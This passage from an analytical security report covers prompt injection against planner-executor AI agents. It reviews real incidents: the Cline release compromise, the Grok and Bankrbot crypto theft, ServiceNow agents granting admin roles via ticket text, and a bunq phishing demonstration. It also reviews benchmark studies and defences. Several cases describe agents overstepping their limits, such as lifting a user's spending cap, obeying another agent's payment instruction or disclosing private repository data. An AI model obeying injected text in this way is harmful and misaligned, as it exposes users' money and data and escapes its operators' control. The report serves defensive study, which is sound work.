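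Limiting the number of actions works for refunds if the amount of each refund is also limited, because each one can then cause only a limited loss. It works much less well for permissions and deployments. A cap of three changes would still allow a single change that opens a whole folder of customer records to an outsider or ships faulty software to every customer.

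## What is publicly known about refunds, permissions and deployments?

SecureFlag's scenario ends with unauthorised refunds, permissions and deployments. Of these, only unauthorised deployment is well documented in a real attack, on the coding tool Cline in early 2026, though investigators partly inferred the link between the injected text and the release. For permissions, the best evidence is a researcher's demonstration on a commercial product. No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a company that paid refunds because a third party had planted text for its agent to read, and the nearest real loss is a cryptocurrency payment.

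### Refunds and other payments

Published accounts of refund fraud by prompt injection are hypothetical. Marr (2026), in *When AI Agents Turn Against You*, tells readers that their agent has just approved a fraudulent refund, but names no company where this happened. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes frauds that retailers could face, including gift card theft. Real cases may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them and an injected refund may look in the accounts like an ordinary mistake by the support team.

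Marr's possible causes include a message hidden in an email and one slipped into a customer-service chat. These frauds differ because a company can restrict what a customer's account may claim in the chat, whereas someone who hides text in an email acts through whoever uses the agent next, who may be an employee allowed to refund any order.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) gives a detailed example of a customer directly manipulating Varda, a fictional company's AI travel agent. Varda's main agent acts as the planner, taking customers' requests and delegating work to two subagents and to tools for flights, payments and email. The customer convinces the main agent that a payment has gone through, and Varda uses its own access to the airline system, which the customer does not have, to book a flight that nobody has paid for.

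In Amit's example, the booking service accepts a payment reference without looking up whether the payment exists, because its designers assumed that the agent had already checked. Varda can also issue refunds, and a refund service that accepted the agent's report of a cancellation without checking it would presumably have the same weakness. Amit adds that the manipulative text could instead come from a web page that a subagent reads while researching a trip, but works through only the case where the customer types it.

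Contestants have tried direct manipulation on a working system. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a public contest, held between March and August 2026 with a prize pool of 6,500 dollars, to get money out of a bank run by an AI agent. It counts 4,371 attempts across 1,128 sessions, nearly all of them in the first week. The contestants were trying hard to win, so their attempts are probably more varied than ones a researcher would write. But they wrote to the agent themselves and had permission to attack it, so the contest provides little evidence about planted text or about how often criminals try either method.

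Criminals have started to plant instructions for AI agents that handle payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent invoices that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails asked for around 88,000 dollars and mostly went to financial controllers. They looked like a familiar kind of invoice fraud, with a fake reply chain and a discount about to expire, but also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that read the inbox. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. Both attacks were used against the public, but neither discovery is evidence that an agent paid. In an event tree, they would be initiating events with unknown outcomes.

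If hidden text in an invoice makes an agent pay a fraudster, it may be unclear who should bear the loss. RUSI, a British security think tank, gives a hypothetical example in its commentary *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* A small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below 1,000 pounds, and hidden text in one of them makes the agent use a fraudster's bank details. UK banks must reimburse payments that the payer did not consent to, but a payer can consent in advance, and the business had authorised the agent to pay invoices. A separate scheme reimburses people whom fraudsters deceive into sending money, but its definition refers to deceiving a consumer, and the rules do not specify whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

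The answer may depend on how narrowly the business worded its permission. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion to choose who gets paid. Ordinary software can also enforce the narrower permission by comparing each account number with a list.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) shows that a stranger could get text in front of a real bank's agent for two cents. Vissers and Van hamme tested the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, by sending a two-cent transfer with an injected instruction in the description field. When the recipient asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description along with the rest of the account data. The instruction made the assistant deliver a personalised phishing message, meant to trick the recipient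 into giving something away.

The only money that moved in this demonstration was the attacker's two cents. The assistant used the customer's own access to the transaction list, and the attack did not depend on a separate planner. Nothing separated the bank's own data from text that a stranger had written into it. The customer would have had good reason to trust the phishing message because it appeared inside the bank's app. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents, but they worked with bunq and name the bank, so their report is easier to check than most vendors' examples.

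The clearest real loss came in May 2026, when an attacker used Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, to steal cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry whose summary is AI-generated, values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token that widened Grok's permissions, then got Grok to decode a Morse code message. Grok's answer contained a payment instruction for Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a wallet, and Bankrbot made the payment.

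CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes the failure mainly to the hand-over between the two bots. Grok only translated a message, but Bankrbot, which watched public posts for commands, treated the translation as an order. The article gives the membership token a smaller role. CryptoSlate's reporters could not examine the attacker's message because it had been deleted, so the exact wording is uncertain. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that most of the money was returned.

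This case shows only the executor's half of the problem, since Grok wrote no plan and the attacker addressed it directly. But Bankrbot acted on another agent's instruction with the wallet's permissions, much as an executor acts on a planner's step. It had no check on whether the wallet's owner had authorised that recipient and that amount. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes such a check and notes that its result would not depend on how the attacker had persuaded the agent.

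A spending limit protects the user's money only if the agent cannot loosen it. In a test at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models lifted a spending cap the user had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Permissions

In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that secures business software, described the best-documented demonstration involving permissions, an attack on ServiceNow's Now Assist AI agents. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and internal records, and the agents can read and change those records. Text in a ticket led agents to recruit other agents, which in some tests gave the attacker an administrator's role.

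Now Assist agents can find and call on each other even if no one has put them in the same workflow, which ServiceNow calls agent discovery. A component called the AiA ReAct Engine passes information between the agents and delegates tasks to them, which AppOmni compares to a manager's work. When the engine needs help with a task, another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent. The engine therefore acts as the planner, although it decides as it goes instead of making a full plan first. The agents with tools are the executors.

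Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. The first could read and summarise tickets, and the second could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could write tickets but could not read other people's, and used that account to put an instruction in a ticket's description. When the administrator gave the first agent a routine task that involved reading the ticket, the agent followed the instruction and brought in the second agent. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

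In other tests, more complex instructions led agents to assign roles to the attacker's account, including the administrator role. Costello also got agents to send information out of the system when it could send email. AppOmni describes the copied ticket in detail but gives the role assignment only a sentence, with no success rate, so there is better evidence that it can happen than of how easily it happens. Its effect would be much larger than that of a copied ticket, which exposes one record, because an attacker with the administrator role can sign in and act without an agent.

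By default, the agents used the rights of the person who started the task. The author of the injected ticket could not open the restricted ticket, but the administrator who started the task could, so the agents could too. As in the example of the support manager's refund, limiting the agents to their user's rights gave no protection.

The missing safeguard was human approval of each sensitive action. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode in which the user reviews what a tool is about to do. According to AppOmni, the attack works only when the tools run unsupervised. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests and did not stop the attack.

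Default settings explain part of the exposure. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined one team, other agents could discover them by default, and both available language models supported discovery. Administrators may not have realised that a harmless agent for reading tickets could call on one that changes records. But the setting that forces supervised tools to run without approval was off by default, so the defaults explain why agents could call on each other more clearly than they explain the lack of approval.

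ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviours were intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow and Costello broadly agree on what the product did, but differ on whether it is acceptable to leave customers to find and change the risky settings. Better documentation protects only the companies that act on it. However, nobody has reported a real attack of this kind on Now Assist, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks.

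AppOmni also found a separate, more conventional flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform (CVE-2025-12420). CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* explains that it could have let someone who was not signed in pose as a legitimate user. ServiceNow treated this one as a security bug. On 30 October 2025 it fixed most of the systems it hosts, and it said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Impersonation does not require a model to follow injected text, and a customer who installed the patch would still need to review how its agents recruit each other.

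An attacker may not need to change any permissions if an agent's existing access is broad enough. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a July 2026 demonstration on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let AI agents handle routine jobs on the code-sharing site. An outsider posted an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent disclosed data from the organisation's private repositories. The outcome resembles that of the earlier GitHub demonstration that Chang and colleagues examine. The attack does not depend on a separate planner. The outsider had no access to the private repositories, so the attack used the agent's access, and the agent could not have disclosed the data if its workflow had been limited to the public repository.

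### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently reached 5 million installs. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company accepts that this amounted to letting every GitHub user run commands there.

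The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, discovered the problem and tried several times to reach Cline before publishing it. The combined accounts give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent that reads bug reports. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in ways that suggest tampering. |
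| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials. |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline replaces it about eight hours later. |

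The agent had no permission to publish Cline or change its source code. But its job and the job that publishes Cline's nightly test versions shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. Someone who could run commands in the agent's job could tamper with files that the nightly job would load. The nightly job held tokens, credentials for publishing software, that also worked for Cline's normal releases. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to get into the build system, then exploit ordinary weaknesses in that system to publish a release.

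The attacker probably took this route. Cline's post-mortem explains how the theft could have happened but does not trace the theft itself. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly jobs and calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test before Khan published it, then used the injection flaw to steal the release credentials. Khan had run that test on a copy of the repository, not on Cline's own, according to an update in the AI Incident Database.

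However the attacker got in, a person rather than an AI agent published the unauthorised version, using a stolen token eight days after Cline had removed the agent. On 9 February Cline had meant to revoke that token but deleted the wrong one. It then checked a page that listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Revoking the correct token would have prevented the release even if the injection had succeeded completely. Cline also told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone holding the token could still publish directly to npm, the public registry from which developers install the program.

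Unlike SecureFlag's scenario, this case had no separate planner. One agent read the bug reports and ran the commands, and the damage spread through files and credentials instead of through a plan that other agents carried out. As in the scenario, each later part of the system accepted what it received from an earlier one.

The harm was small. The unauthorised version left Cline's own program unchanged and added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). Researchers at Endor Labs rated the impact as low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline found no unauthorised versions of its code editor extensions, which had worried Khan most because they can update automatically. But the impact was low in large part because of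 what the attacker chose to add, since the same token could have published malicious software.

Cline has since removed the AI agents that handled bug reports, stopped using shared caches in jobs with publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build. The last two changes would also protect against an attacker who got into the build system without prompt injection.

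### The Codex demonstration

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar weakness at OpenAI. The company used an agent to suggest labels for issues in the public repository of Codex, its coding tool. An injected instruction let the two researchers run code inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. They then escaped from the sandbox and, through further weaknesses that included a shared cache, gained control over what OpenAI's release process could publish to npm. Developers download the official Codex package millions of times a month.

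Worty and Madder demonstrated this attack on OpenAI's own systems and published it in November 2026 with the company's permission. They say a real attacker could have produced a malicious release, and they do not report that any user received one. As at Cline, a single agent read the issues, and the access that the attack exploited belonged to the company's own automated jobs. Unlike Cline's agent, OpenAI's ran in a sandbox, which made the attack harder because the researchers had to escape it first.

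In both cases, the agent did clerical work. Sorting bug reports and suggesting labels do not require access to releases, so a list of the agent's official duties would not have revealed the danger. Even people looking for such problems can dismiss them. Worty and Madder work for Depi, whose security product had flagged the Codex workflow, but some of Depi's customers had assumed the warning was a false alarm.

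### Releases compromised by other means

In the Amazon Q incident of July 2025, an attacker also got text into a software release, but did not use prompt injection or need a model to read or obey anything. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build system for the assistant's extension to the Visual Studio Code editor used a GitHub token with excessive permissions. The attacker used that token to add malicious code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

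The planted code contained a prompt telling an AI assistant to wipe data. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the attacker added the code on 13 July, that AWS released it on 17 July, and that the stated aim was to warn users about weak security. The order of events was the reverse of that at Cline, since the release was compromised first and could then have delivered a harmful instruction to AI assistants on users' machines.

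By luck, a syntax error prevented the code from running. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that AWS said no customers lost data. The missing safeguards were a token with narrower permissions and a review that would have caught the new code before release. A better defence against prompt injection would not have replaced either of them.

Amazon Q also had prompt injection flaws, which AWS dealt with separately. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an October bulletin, responds to findings by the security blog Embrace The Red. In an open chat session, the assistant, which runs on the developer's own machine, could run certain commands on a malicious file without asking the user for confirmation. These flaws do not explain how the July code got into a release.

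An attack in September 2026 looked even more like the one on Cline, but it was not prompt injection, because it did not require a language model to misread anything. Someone posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed code changes to 61 public GitHub repositories, most of them within 43 minutes, and each contained a hidden command. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the attack worked only where an automated job pasted the text directly into a command for the operating system. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

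## How often does planner injection succeed?

Public incidents cannot give a success rate because hardly anyone reports failed attempts. Researchers attack test systems and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the attack works. In PEAR, the most direct test of a planner with a separate executor, text placed in the planner's input achieved the attacker's goal in 73 to 89 per cent of runs. OpenAI's October 2026 results for GPT-6 Sol imply a rate of about 3 per cent for instructions hidden in outside material. Some of that difference is probably progress, since PEAR used models from 2025, but the tests also put the text in different places. Neither rate estimates how often a real company will lose money.

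### Injection at three points in PEAR

Dong and colleagues gave their planner-executor systems 84 ordinary user tasks: 14 in banking, 17 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel planning, and 33 in a workspace of calendars, emails and files. One banking task is to change next month's rent payment to 1,200. They took the tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, revising some and dropping a few that never succeeded.

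The researchers paired each task with ten harmful actions and with ten privacy leaks, which gave 840 combinations for each goal. The harmful actions included setting up recurring payments to the attacker, changing someone's travel plans and deleting calendar events. They ran each experiment three times. They left out a third goal, wasting the system's time and computing power, because the added text lengthens a run anyway, which would have distorted the measurement.

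A program scored each attack. An attack aimed at a harmful action succeeded if the system performed the action, and one aimed at a leak succeeded if specific pieces of private information appeared in what the system wrote or did. This test is strict because an altered plan doesn't count as a success unless the harm follows.

Dong and colleagues placed the attack text in the planner's initial input, the planner's instructions to the executor, or the executor's reply. The GPT system had a GPT-5-mini planner and a GPT-5-nano executor, and the Gemini system used Gemini-2.5-flash for both roles. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

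| Goal and system | Planner's input | Executor's input | Executor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action, GPT | 82.0 | 60.6 | 76.1 |
| Harmful action, Gemini | 88.6 | 85.4 | 77.9 |
| Privacy leak, GPT | 72.7 | 52.9 | 57.4 |
| Privacy leak, Gemini | 78.5 | 64.3 | 67.9 |

Injection worked best through the planner's input in every row, though its lead over the executor's input ranged from 3 to 21 points. Much like Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute this to a planner's error spreading to every later sub-task. The executor's instructions may also have contributed. They told it to carry out the planner's steps exactly in the given order, so it received any text injected into its own input alongside a finished plan it had to follow, while text injected into the planner's input could become the plan itself.

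In the table's last column, Dong and colleagues count an injection in the executor's reply as an attack on the executor, but the planner reads that reply before deciding what to do next. In three of the four rows, injecting the reply succeeded more often than injecting the executor's input, which supports the concern about replanning.

They also put the attack into the agents' system prompts. For harmful actions, this succeeded in 84.4 per cent of runs with the GPT planner's prompt and 70.9 per cent with the GPT executor's. Gemini's rate was 85.2 per cent for both. Few outsiders could do this, because anyone who can rewrite the operator's instructions already has extensive access to the company's systems.

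### What PEAR's rates assume

All of these rates assume that the attack text reached the planner. Dong and colleagues put it straight into the message, whereas a malicious email must get past the spam filter and then be retrieved for some task. If another agent summarises the email first, the summary must also preserve the instruction. In the event tree for support tickets, PEAR's figures therefore belong on the branch where a planner has already read the injected text. They don't measure how many such texts a company receives.

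The injected text also arrived in the planner's initial input, where a legitimate request would normally appear, so it looked less suspicious than it would have in a tool result. The researchers wrote linking sentences by hand to make each attack fit its surroundings, with different versions for GPT and Gemini. The system had no policy check or human approval between the plan and the action.

In another PEAR experiment, Dong and colleagues submitted the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, with no other task around them. The GPT system carried out 85.0 per cent of the harmful actions when they were requested directly, and 82.0 per cent when the same kind of request was attached to somebody else's task. For the Gemini system, the figures were 83.5 per cent for direct requests and 88.6 per cent for injected ones. Both planners seem to have treated the injected text much as they would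 have treated a user's request. Many of the failed injections may have been tasks that the system would have refused or failed to complete even if its user had asked.

Measured success also depends on whether the attacker optimises the text. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, found that fixed attack texts rarely succeeded more than 25 per cent of the time, while optimised ones reached 58 per cent on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 11.5 per cent on GPT-5-nano. PEAR used the same two models and drew on the same benchmark, and its unoptimised texts succeeded much more often than even the optimised ones in *Learning to Inject*. The comparison is rough because the attackers' goals differed, but it suggests that the position of the text in PEAR mattered at least as much as its wording.

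Replacing the one-in-five assumption in the worked event tree with PEAR's 82 per cent would raise the expected number of wrongful refunds without any check from 40 to 164 a month. That would be a reasonable worst case for a system that pastes customers' text into the planner's request. The figure is probably much too high for a system that marks the text as outside material and uses a model trained to ignore instructions in it.

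### What PlanFlip counts as success

The other large study of planners, PlanFlip, covers more models but uses a weaker measure of success. Wang attacked nine models in 3,479 runs, using four tasks: a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan. In each run, a single model played the planner, the executor and a reviewer, which labelled the result "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe".

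An attack counted as successful if the reviewer's verdict was "drifted" or "unsafe". GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 68 per cent, followed by Qwen-Plus at 57 per cent and Grok-3 at 41 per cent. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were close to zero. These rates are the shares of attacks that the reviewer noticed. An attack that changed the whole plan counted as a failure if the reviewer approved the plan, although a real attacker would prefer that outcome. A company with GPT-5 in all three roles would at least have been warned in 68 per cent of the attacked runs.

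The measure is meaningless when there is no reviewer. Wang reports 100 per cent success for all nine models in that condition, reasoning that nothing was there to reject an altered plan. This figure follows from how the measure is defined and is not evidence that every plan changed. It also conflicts with another passage in the paper, which puts DeepSeek-R1's rate in the same condition at no more than 15 per cent.

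PlanFlip has a better measure that does not depend on the reviewer. It compares the attacked plan with the normal one:

S = d(π, π′) / max(|π|, |π′|)

π is the normal plan, π′ is the attacked plan, d is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and vertical bars give the number of steps in a plan. In the laptop example, the normal plan had four steps and the attacked plan had five. Two steps changed and one was new, so S = 3/5, or 0.6.

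For GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the average shift S was between 0.45 and 0.77 depending on the attack, even though their reviewers flagged almost nothing. The attacks therefore seem to have changed many of those plans. S does not measure harm, though. If only the account number in the laptop plan had changed, S would have been 0.25, but the money would still have gone to the wrong person. A harmless reordering could score higher. Models also tend to write somewhat different plans each time, even without an attack, so the attacks may not account for all of the shift.

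Wang recognised this last problem and had two other models score 200 runs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B on how well the plan matched the goal. Plans written without an attack scored a perfect 1. Attacked plans approved by the system's own reviewer averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. Wang concludes that a reviewer built on the same model as the planner tends to miss the changes an attack makes.

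The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Wang describes the two judges as independent of the attacked systems, but one was Llama-3.3-70B, itself one of the two systems under review, so only DeepSeek-V3.1 was an outside judge of Llama's plans. The two judges also agreed closely (correlation 0.94), whereas the Llama judge should have been unusually generous to Llama's plans if sharing a model had blinded the reviewer. The judges and the reviewer may have differed partly because the judges gave a score between 0 and 1, while the reviewer had to choose one of three verdicts. A plan worth 0.8 could fairly count as aligned.

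With DeepSeek-R1, the reviewer flagged nothing and the plans had a shift of exactly zero under every attack, across roughly 200 runs. Wang attributes this to the model's written reasoning, which may lead it to check each piece of context against the goal. That may be right, but it is unusual for a model to produce an identical plan every time, and the zero could also come from how the study recorded or compared the plans.

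Wang tested two defences. The first looks for keywords that connect each step to the original goal. The second has a different model plan the same job and raises an alarm if the two plans differ by more than 0.4. For most models, at least one of the two detected 90 to 100 per cent of the attacks. But under some attacks, the second defence also flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan, even though those plans had not changed. Ordinary differences in how the two models plan triggered those alarms, so a company using this check could expect many false alarms. With both defences on, the attack success rate against GPT-5 fell only from 68 to 55 per cent.

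### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

Wang concludes that more capable planners are more vulnerable because stronger models follow instructions more faithfully, including an attacker's. Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion within each model family, and Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency with malicious tool descriptions. If they are right, companies that upgrade their planners could be making them more vulnerable to injection.

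PEAR's data support this trend less well than its conclusion suggests. The trend rests on three combinations of planner and executor in each of two model families. Dong and colleagues cite the example of a GPT combination that completed about 72 per cent of user tasks and carried out 82.5 per cent of harmful requests, against 70 and 81.0 per cent for another. Those differences are smaller than the study's margins of error. The GPT combination with the highest rate of carrying out harmful requests, 85.0 per cent, used the weaker planner, GPT-5-mini.

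The comparison between the two model families does not follow this trend. In PEAR's memory experiment, which gave the systems more rounds to finish, the GPT combinations completed 82 to 87 per cent of user tasks and the Gemini ones 55 to 68 per cent, yet the GPT systems carried out slightly fewer of the harmful requests. The trend also comes from the experiment in which the attacker made the request directly, so it concerns obedience to a harmful user more than resistance to injected text.

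PlanFlip's case rests largely on GPT-5's score of 68 per cent, which counts the attacks that the reviewer detected. GPT-5 was also the reviewer, so a model better at detecting attacks would score higher even if its plans changed no more often than other models' plans. The shift measure avoids this problem. GPT-5's plans shifted by 0.52 to 0.57, well within the range of 0.45 to 0.77 for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, so the supposedly most vulnerable model was about average on that measure. PlanFlip's results for reasoning models are also inconclusive, since DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attacks and o1 did not.

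Results from 2026 count more strongly against a general link, because newer models resisted injection better. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used it to train its production models. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as an earlier model on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. It later found GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan.

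These findings can be consistent if capability has two opposing effects. A stronger model is better at carrying out whatever it takes to be its task, so an injected instruction that it follows is more likely to lead to harm. It may also be better at detecting that an instruction came from the wrong person, particularly if developers have trained it to do so. Early tests of models with little such training would mostly measure the first effect.

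Safety has not improved with every new model. Anthropic found that on coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A company therefore cannot assume that upgrading will make its planner safer, but the late-2026 evidence gives it little reason to keep an older model for safety.

### Scores for recent models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a planner that reads customers' emails and web pages.

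The previous version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 0.05 per cent for direct attacks and 3.77 per cent for indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test both times, the indirect rate fell by about a quarter in two months. TechRepublic warns that such rates are not the probability of a breach. The developer chooses the attacks in the test, but a company's risk depends on what real attackers send and what the agent has permission to do.

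Those rates describe single attacks. An attacker who can open one support ticket can usually open another, and repeated attempts can succeed much more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

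If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would be enough to succeed 98 per cent of the time. In fact, 200 attempts raised the success rate only to 78.6 per cent, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. The average therefore doesn't show how vulnerable a particular company is. Its planner may withstand persistent attackers or be compromised after a handful of tickets, depending on its situation.

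GPT-6 Sol's score is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. At 2.87 per cent per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may be lower, though an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one who repeats the same text. Someone who emails a planner often gets no feedback to learn from, but an attacker seeking a refund can see whether the money arrives.

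A published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attackers who adapted their approach succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tests, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 per cent is the chance of success for each attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 56 per cent. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is close to immune in that setting. Either way, Fable 5's reported rate was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's.

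Both companies have since released newer models, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so these scores are no longer the latest. The scores also measure a model's resistance to injection, whereas PEAR measured a whole planner-executor system. With GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate, the worked event tree would give about 6 wrongful refunds a month without a check, compared with 164 at PEAR's rate, though neither number is a forecast. A planner built on a recent model could do worse than its score if its executors follow its instructions without checking them, or better if it never receives the outside text.

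### Tests and recorded incidents

Prompt injection often succeeds in tests, but there is no long list of real losses. On 4 August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is separate from its list for agents, and ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

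The ranking can differ so much from the record because OWASP gave more weight to a vote among practitioners than to incident data. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave these data a weight of about 25 per cent and the vote about 75 per cent. First place therefore mainly reflects what practitioners worry about, and does not show that injection is the most common cause of harm.

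OWASP attributes the low public count of incidents to working defences. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and that the count therefore understates the risk. Invicti, a security company, states flatly that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

Alternatively, attacks may still be rare. Criminals can already steal money with ordinary invoice fraud and stolen passwords, and an attack on a planner is profitable only if the planner's executors can move money or data without approval. Researchers have found injected text in invoices and on websites, which shows that some criminals are trying it but doesn't show that many are.

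OWASP's explanation is that few injected texts alter a plan or get past the checks. Another possibility is that few injected texts arrive at all. The total losses are consistent with either explanation. The difference matters because defences that work today may well keep working for a while, but the number of attacks could rise quickly if criminals found the method profitable.

Tests offer some evidence against the strongest version of OWASP's explanation. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 let through more than half of the persistent attacks when the model worked on a screen. If many deployed agents were that exposed and many attackers that persistent, more successful attacks would probably have come to light. But such tests mostly leave out another defence, limiting what an agent may do. OWASP advises companies to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model and to restrict what the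 model can access.

The record may also be missing cases. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, and a harm repository can include only events that somebody noticed. Misinformation is easy to notice because users see the false answer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation is among the leading risks by number of incidents, although it ranks seventh overall. A refund triggered by prompt injection can be mistaken for a clerical error.

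Some injections may be in the data under another category, because an incident can be filed by its cause or by its result. OWASP's second-ranked risk is the disclosure of sensitive information, which is often the goal of an injection. Its third is excessive agency, meaning damage that an AI system does because it has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026) that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this third risk. If an executor makes a payment because of an injected instruction, the incident could reasonably be filed under excessive agency.

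Counts of blocked attempts would help show whether the numbers are low because defences work or because attacks are rare. Companies' logs should contain many injected texts that a model ignored or a check stopped if defences are the reason, and few if attacks are rare. Public incident databases cannot provide these counts, because a blocked attempt normally leaves no incident to report.

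## Does it help to plan before reading untrusted text?

Planning before reading untrusted text helps. In plan-then-execute, the planner works only from the request and the list of tools, and the system opens emails, tickets and web pages after the plan is finished, so their text cannot add a step to it. In PEAR, attacks succeeded most often when the injected text was in the planner's initial input, which the planner read before it wrote anything. Planning first protects the choice of steps much better than the values that go into them, and agents built this way usually complete fewer of their users' tasks.

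### A refund planned in advance

Suppose a support employee asks the company's agents to deal with the ticket about the cracked laptop. The request tells them to check that the sender placed the order, apply the returns policy, refund the original card if the claim qualifies, and close the ticket. The planner sees this request but not the ticket, and writes a plan:

1. Open the ticket and extract the order number and the reason for the claim.
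2. Look up the order and confirm that the sender placed it.
3. Compare the reason with the returns policy.
4. If the claim qualifies, refund the price in the order record to the card in the order record. Otherwise, send a refusal.
5. Email the sender and close the ticket.

The planner's job ends there. The executor opens the ticket, and a model without tools extracts the order number and the reason.

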